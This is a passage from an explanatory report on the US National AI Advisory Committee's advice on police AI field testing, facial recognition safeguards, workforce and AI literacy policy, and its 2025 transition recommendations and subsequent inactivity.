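The subcommittee's longest project dealt partly with errors. Vendors usually test their products in clean conditions, often without an independent check of the results. A field test measures how a tool performs in real police work before an agency fully adopts it. NAIAC's *Field Testing of Law Enforcement AI Tools* (2024) includes an example checklist for designing a field test.

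The agency first describes the tool, the limits on its use, and what officers would do without it, which serves as the baseline. Every measurement must be possible both with and without the tool. The agency then picks the strongest method it can manage from a list of six. These range from comparing a case with a similar one in which police did not use the tool, the weakest, to a blind randomized trial, the strongest, in which the tool is used on randomly chosen cases and officers don't know whether a recommendation came from AI.

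The checklist has four broad groups of measurements:

- accuracy, including false alarms, missed cases, wrongful searches and arrests, and the share of crimes solved
- differences in any of these between groups of people, such as by race, age or neighborhood
- costs to the public, including lost privacy, time spent in questioning, fear, and people avoiding protests
- effects on officers' time, police budgets, crime and public trust

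Some of this is hard to measure. If AI scans bags for weapons, police can check its alarms by searching the bags, where the law allows, but they will rarely learn what was in the bags it passed. The members also warned that a gap between groups does not by itself prove discrimination, since something else may explain it.

Their main example was a study of the Miami police's Real Time Crime Center, which found 66% better odds of solving a violent crime when the center helped. If police solve 40% of similar cases without the center, 66% better odds would raise that to about 53%. The researchers did not assign cases at random, so the center may have had easier ones in ways they could not adjust for. The result covers the center's technologies together, so it doesn't measure what any one AI tool contributed.

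The agency would publish the plan and the results, even if it decided against the tool. Otherwise, the public would hear mainly about the successes. An agency could skip the test if another agency had already tested the tool under much the same policy and conditions.

The recommendations became softer between the drafts and the final paper. NAIAC's April 2024 draft included an option for Congress to limit some federal grants to state and local police who field-tested AI that affects rights. The subcommittee set this option aside after members pointed out that it imposed a duty without funding it. The objection was fair, but OMB's rules cover only federal agencies, not the more than 17,500 state and local ones. The final paper recommends offering these agencies funding and equipment if they volunteer. The July draft still recommended that OMB promote "the Field Test Checklist", while the final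 version refers to "a standardized approach".

The full committee passed the recommendations with edits on 22 July. It unanimously approved the findings, which contain the checklist, on 4 September, according to FedScoop's *Law enforcement agencies need standardized AI field testing, presidential advisers say*.

Some press coverage misreported what this vote did. Biometric Update's *Federal law enforcement must now conduct transparent, standardized AI field testing* presented the paper as a set of actions that agencies "must now undertake". The committee had no power to order anything; it advised that OMB "should recommend" this form of testing. FedScoop's summary of its own story also referred to recommendations "to require" the checklist, although Bambauer told its reporter that the checklist was only guidance. The confusion is understandable, because binding OMB rules already required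 federal agencies to test AI in real-world conditions.

### The facial recognition draft

In July 2024 the subcommittee also finished NAIAC's *Discussing a Framework for the Responsible Use of Facial Recognition Technology* (2024), a draft for the full committee to debate. The subcommittee's members thought that the technology could help police, that unconstrained use was a serious risk to civil rights, and that current law did not handle either the benefit or the risk well.

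They proposed several safeguards without offering alternatives. Vendors would have to show high accuracy across demographic groups in NIST's tests. A trained person would review each match before anyone acted on it, and the agency would log every search. At least once a year, police would delete the booking photos of people who had been acquitted or whose charges had been dropped. They would also tell defendants about any face search in their case, even if it had not identified them. This answered a question O'Sullivan had asked in February.

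On other points the members could not agree, so they set out the options:

| Question | Options |
|---|---|
| Who decides whether police may have the technology? | Police, after informing local government; local government; the state legislature |
| For which crimes may they use it? | Any offense that allows an arrest; serious offenses only |
| How much does a match count as evidence? | Nothing; as much as an anonymous tip; nothing unless independent field tests support it |
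| May police search photos collected by private companies? | Yes; yes, if the company meets security standards; no |
| May police put a matched person in a lineup? | Only with independent evidence; yes, but a witness's choice is not enough for an arrest |

How much a match should count as evidence matters most to someone the software wrongly matches. If a match counts for nothing, police have to build their whole case for an arrest from other evidence. Members who wanted to give it some weight compared it to an anonymous tip, which can support a case but isn't enough on its own. Others thought the weight should depend on how well the system had performed in similar conditions. A witness at a lineup may also wrongly identify an innocent person the software matched, because facial recognition picks out people who look like the person in the image.

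Members disagreed about which databases police should search. Several strongly objected to searching booking photos, because this keeps turning up people whom police have arrested before. A slight majority therefore preferred privately collected databases, which "cast a wider net". But these databases also include people who have never had any contact with police, and one option would have banned such databases, including those built from photos on the internet.

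Members also disagreed about speed. At least one worried that instant matches would lead officers to rush and misjudge, but the majority, relying partly on briefings from the Miami and New York police, thought quick leads were worth the added risk. The draft leaves mass surveillance for later, including its use to find missing children. Some members saw that as one of the best uses of the technology, while others feared that cameras installed to find children would end up being used for other purposes.

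NAIAC invited public comments on the draft, as Biometric Update's *Police use of facial recognition technology subject of upcoming public NAIAC meeting* (2024) reported. The agenda for 4 September gave the subject 75 minutes, with three outside speakers. There is no sign that the committee adopted the draft. NIST's index includes five other recommendations that began in the subcommittee, but not this one. It also omits a proposal, which the subcommittee had approved 6–0 in April, for statewide collections of body camera footage for researchers.

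### Did the government follow the advice?

OMB issued its final rules in March 2024, about a month after the committee's first votes on police AI. *White House AI Policy* (2024), by the Policing Project at New York University's law school, welcomed the rules for binding the FBI and Customs and Border Protection as much as any other agency. It also found them stronger than the November draft. But the Policing Project had itself asked for several of the changes, and had separately urged OMB to apply exemptions for law enforcement narrowly. Because the committee was one of several groups giving advice, the timing alone doesn't show that it influenced OMB.

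The final rules already required real-world testing and independent evaluation, and the committee's paper on field tests built on that requirement. The rules did not require yearly usage figures, so the committee asked for them in May. In September, it was still asking OMB to make clear that agencies must publish their test plans and results.

The Justice Department began disclosing more before the committee voted. FedScoop's *AI advisory committee wants law enforcement agencies to rethink use case inventory* (2024) reported that the department had recently added to its inventory, including the FBI's use of Rekognition, Amazon's image and video analysis software. The vote can't have caused these additions, but the subcommittee's earlier questions may have helped.

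In April 2025 the Trump administration's OMB replaced the 2024 rules with memorandum M-25-21. The memorandum merged rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI into one category, "high-impact AI". Agencies still have to test such systems before using them and to publish inventories.

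## What did it advise on jobs, and what changed under President Trump?

The committee's first advice on jobs was mostly about the government's own staff. In the Year One report, NAIAC (2023) expected AI to create some occupations, shrink others and change many more. But only one of the six actions under its workforce theme dealt with the wider labor market. In that action, the committee asked the administration to support the Labor Department's efforts to modernize its data on jobs. HSToday quoted the committee as saying this could help workers "not only adapt to a changing workplace, but also thrive".

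Four other actions were about training or recruiting federal employees, including experts who would join the government for short periods. The sixth was to reform immigration policy so the country could attract and keep foreign tech workers.

The committee put the action that would have protected workers most directly under trustworthy AI. Federal agencies had warned that using software to hire and monitor employees can violate disability discrimination law. The Justice Department listed one attorney for its program on civil rights and AI, and had requested 24 full-time staff. The committee backed the request and recommended at least $4.45 million more for the department.

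### Campaigns for the public

In late 2023 the committee took up AI literacy among people outside the government. NAIAC's *Enhancing AI Literacy for the United States of America* (2023) defined AI literacy as a basic understanding of AI's benefits, risks and opportunities, and of how it affects daily life. The committee wanted companies, federal agencies and nonprofits to run a national campaign together, giving priority to groups such as students, underrepresented communities and the adults most likely to lose their jobs to AI.

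The committee advised agencies to open existing grants to nonprofits that teach AI literacy, and proposed a central website and app listing what was available. It also advised the government to work with states on school and college teaching, with professional bodies such as the American Bar Association on licensing requirements, and with libraries and museums on informal learning. Because about 20% of American households had no internet at home, it advised planning for some of this to happen offline.

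To pay for the campaign, the committee proposed a fund modeled on the Universal Service Fund, which subsidizes phone and internet service. Telecom companies have to pay into that fund, but AI companies would have paid into the new one voluntarily. The alternative was to ask Congress to raise the money.

The committee based part of its case on a Pew survey, in which the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023. Some people may have become more worried as they learned more about AI, so the increase doesn't show that they misunderstood it.

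In the same month, NAIAC's *National Campaign on Lifelong AI Career Success* (2023) asked the administration to help older workers, especially veterans, military spouses and caregivers. The campaign would challenge myths about their ability to do high-tech work, advise them on changing careers, and get measurable commitments from employers to hire, mentor and train them. The committee did not specify a budget. Its evidence covered barriers these groups already faced, such as long-term unemployment, but not AI's effect on their jobs.

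NIST also lists an October 2023 recommendation on skills for people with criminal records, called *Second Chance Skills and Opportunity Moonshot*.

### From training to a "just transition"

At the meeting of 22 February 2024, the working group on jobs said it planned to put less weight on teaching workers to use AI and more on "a just transition to a new era of AI-assisted work", according to NAIAC's minutes. Amanda Ballantyne of the AFL-CIO and Trooper Sanders, a former nonprofit executive, led the group. Unions use "just transition" for policies that keep workers who lose their jobs from bearing most of the cost of economic change. A course in AI tools helps someone whose next job involves AI, but it doesn't replace their income until they find that job.

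The group also planned to work on better measures of labor output, education after high school, and worker protections and their enforcement. Outside speakers called for such protections at the listening session on 10 July. According to NAIAC's minutes, Aurum Linh of the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against harm from AI, wanted to stop employers from automating jobs in retaliation for strikes. Susan Scott Parker, an adviser on disability and business, wanted federal agencies to jointly test AI hiring tools and develop best practices. Members asked how federal purchasing rules could make the use of AI in hiring fairer.

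The group then held two panels called "AI and Just Transitions for American Workers". For the first, on 1 August, NAIAC's *Agenda* (2024) promised "worker-first approaches" and argued that dignified jobs with room to advance would make the economy more competitive. For the second, on 4 September, NAIAC scheduled 85 minutes with four speakers:

- Gil Alterovitz, the senior AI official at the Department of Veterans Affairs
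- Darnell Epps, founder of the company Thurgood Industries
- Nicole Smith, chief economist at Georgetown University's Center on Education and the Workforce
- John Soroushian of the Bipartisan Policy Center, a think tank

None of the four represented a union, although Ballantyne was one of the moderators.

The panels were briefings, so the committee made no recommendations to the government on either day. Its October agenda included approving draft proceedings, but proceedings are non-decisional, and these are the ones missing from the web. NIST's index lists no recommendation on jobs after November 2023. The committee therefore had no formal advice on a just transition or worker protections when it began writing for the next president.

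### The report to the Trump administration

Members started on that report before the presidential election of 5 November 2024. For its San Diego meeting on 10 October, NAIAC scheduled nearly two and a half hours to discuss a list of possible topics, and a briefing by Alondra Nelson on the final report of a United Nations advisory body on AI. The committee later cited the UN report several times in its advice to Trump.

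The vote came on 28 January 2025, eight days into Trump's second term. He had revoked Biden's AI order on his first day. The Federal Register had announced a three-hour meeting with outside briefings, but NAIAC's agenda allowed one hour and listed a single document. FedScoop reported, without giving a count, that the committee voted in favor.

The draft *NAIAC Insights for the Administration of President Donald J. Trump* (NAIAC, 2025) lists ten focus areas. The last column compares them with the Year One report.

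| Focus area | Main proposals | Compared with 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| AI and the workforce | A summit with state and local governments; a joint plan by federal agencies for workers displaced by AI | Same theme, new proposals |
| AI awareness and literacy | A national campaign | Not among the 24 actions |
| AI in education | A version of the NIST framework for schools; hackathons to develop teaching tools | New |
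| AI in science | A funding strategy across research agencies | Same theme; research resource kept |
| AI in health | A subcommittee on using patient data; a task force on health technology | New |
| AI in government | Full staffing of the National AI Initiative Office; a shared way for agencies to test AI models | Staffing kept, testing new |
| Small business, entrepreneurs and nonprofits | A task force led by the Small Business Administration | Kept, with a lead agency |
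| AI governance | Safety guidelines; more money for the AI Safety Institute; international alignment | NIST funding and some international proposals kept |
| AI for the American people | A short list of national priorities; a public call for comments | New |
| AI in law enforcement | A White House task force on scams, stalking and other threats that AI makes worse | Left to the subcommittee in 2023 |

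Five "cross-cutting priorities" connect these areas:

1. promoting US competitiveness and innovation
2. increasing the government's capacity and AI literacy
3. advancing national priorities, such as education, health care and science
4. using partnerships between government and business
5. advancing American leadership in AI governance

Trustworthy AI was the committee's first theme in 2023, but by 2025 it was no longer a heading and competitiveness came first. The committee also changed its argument for safety research. It wrote that investors and customers would not trust AI without safety benchmarks, so the market would struggle. It put the AI Safety Institute's budget at about $10 million and compared this with some $290 billion of venture capital invested in AI over five years. That comparison doesn't show how much the institute needed, and the committee again didn't give an amount.

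Several Year One proposals disappeared, including the Chief Responsible AI Officer, the Emerging Technology Council, the climate coalition and more money for civil rights enforcement. The committee still addressed rights. It named the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights as one basis for federal guidelines, and it quoted Trump's own orders from 2019 and 2020, which had called for protecting civil liberties and privacy. Quoting those orders was sensible because Trump had just revoked Biden's AI order.

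The biggest omission was police use of AI. The law enforcement section is about crimes that people commit with AI tools. The committee warned the proposed task force about free speech and overcriminalization, but repeated none of the subcommittee's recommendations on inventories, use policies, yearly figures or field tests, all of which the committee had approved in the previous twelve months.

The committee also wrote, incorrectly, that Trump had signed the National AI Initiative Act, the act that led to its creation, on 20 December 2019. Trump vetoed the defense bill that contained the act in December 2020, and Congress overrode the veto on 1 January 2021.

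Some of the advice was out of date almost immediately. The committee wanted the administration to announce its list of AI priorities at the Paris AI summit, which opened on 10 February, 13 days after the vote. The report had to go through NIST and the Commerce Secretary before it could reach the White House, according to Nextgov/FCW's *AI advisory committee has voted to finalize transition recommendations* (2025).

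An unnamed person familiar with the report told Nextgov/FCW that the committee hoped to share a final draft within days. By then the eighth focus area had become "AI standards and governance", so someone had edited the text. No final version seems to be online. NIST's index doesn't show whether one exists, because it covers only papers up to 21 January 2025, a week before the vote.

### What was left of the advice on jobs?

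Compared with the Year One report, the draft includes more to help people who lose their jobs and less to help people whose employers use AI to manage them.

The committee recommended a joint strategy for displaced workers that would combine training with easier access to public assistance. It said many training programs were too narrow to be useful, and that people between jobs might need help with food, health care and housing. This was the main idea behind a just transition, although the committee no longer used the phrase. FedScoop reported that Sanders made an economic argument for the strategy at the meeting, saying that every bit of "friction and inconvenience and frustration" could delay people from contributing to growth.

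The committee also suggested a "GI Bill" for AI skills, named after the law that paid for veterans' education following the Second World War. It didn't say who would qualify or what this would cost.

It repeated none of the six workforce actions from 2023 as a separate proposal. It dropped immigration reform and better labor market data, and reduced the four actions on federal staff to a general call for more AI expertise in agencies. It made no separate proposals for older workers, military spouses, caregivers or people with criminal records, and it omitted the worker protections that the group had planned in February 2024. The nearest substitute was guidance for small businesses and nonprofits on using AI responsibly in hiring and management.

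NAIAC still promoted AI literacy, but with a different emphasis. It described literacy as "both familiarity with and adoption of AI by average Americans", and called a lack of literacy and fear of AI barriers to wide adoption. Susan Gonzales, who led this part, said the campaign was meant "simply to raise curiosity and hopefully to lower fear". Someone who understands AI well and decides not to use it would count as literate under the 2023 definition, but perhaps not under this one. The committee still wanted people to make informed choices and still paid special attention to women and underrepresented communities, but it left out the literacy fund.

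The Trump administration later adopted something close to the labor data proposal that the committee had dropped. FedScoop (2026) reported that under the AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Labor Department was to lead a sustained effort to evaluate AI's effects on the labor market and workers. The department planned an AI Workforce Hub for this, and in April 2026 an official expected to unveil it in "the coming months", with previously unshared company data. According to the Department of Labor's *AI Workforce Hub* page, researchers there will study changes in demand for jobs and skills, and AI's effects on productivity. The hub resembles the Year One action, but there is no evidence that the idea came from the committee.

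### The committee since January 2025

Miriam Vogel, the chair, told the January meeting that the recommendations were "intended to be the start of a dialog" with the administration. The terms of most members (23, including Vogel) ended less than three months later, in April 2025, according to NAIAC's saved web page.

Only four members had terms that ran longer, to September 2027. The Department of Commerce had appointed them in September 2024:

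- Aneesh Chopra of the company Arcadia, the first US Chief Technology Officer
- Beth Cobert, a former acting head of the federal personnel office
- Angie Cooper of Heartland Forward, formerly of Walmart
- Christopher Howard, an executive at Arizona State University

The committee needs at least nine members, so four is too few. The Commerce Secretary can give members a second term, so some of the 23 could have stayed on, but no reappointments seem to have been announced. The terms of all ten members of the Law Enforcement Subcommittee were due to end in March 2026.

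NIST has continued to look for new members. In an undated call for nominations, it wrote that members might have to advise on topics from the AI Action Plan, "including AI innovation, AI infrastructure, and international AI diplomacy and security". The call must date from July 2025 or later, because the plan came out that month. NIST did not list jobs among the topics, although the law still requires the committee to advise on them. The call was on NAIAC's page at NIST in July 2026.

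There is no sign of a meeting after January 2025. If none took place, the committee has missed its minimum of two a year. It may also have missed a reporting deadline. The law requires a report at least every three years, so the next was due by May 2026 if the count starts from the Year One report. The deadline would be later if the Year Two report counts, or if the committee formally submitted its report to Trump.

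Many other panels of outside experts have closed. The second Trump administration terminated more than 100 science-focused federal committees, according to a *Nature* analysis cited in *The U.S. relied on these science advisers*, a 2026 NPR story carried by Michigan Public. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, counted 150 terminated at science agencies in 2025 alone. The White House said that the committees it dissolved "were found to be redundant, unnecessary, or ineffective".

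Applying that explanation to NAIAC would be a mistake, because the story doesn't mention the committee and NIST was still inviting nominations for it in July 2026. By contrast, a panel on long COVID received an email ending its work "effective immediately" before it had met once. Neither NIST nor the White House seems to have explained why NAIAC stopped meeting.

The administration has had other sources of advice on AI. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy led work on the AI Action Plan, which drew on more than 10,000 public comments, according to the House Science Committee (2026). The office's director is Michael Kratsios, who was Chief Technology Officer in Trump's first term. NAIAC had cited his appointment to that earlier post as an example to follow. Congress also had advice from a House task force, led by a Republican and a Democrat, which published 66 key findings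 on AI in December 2024.
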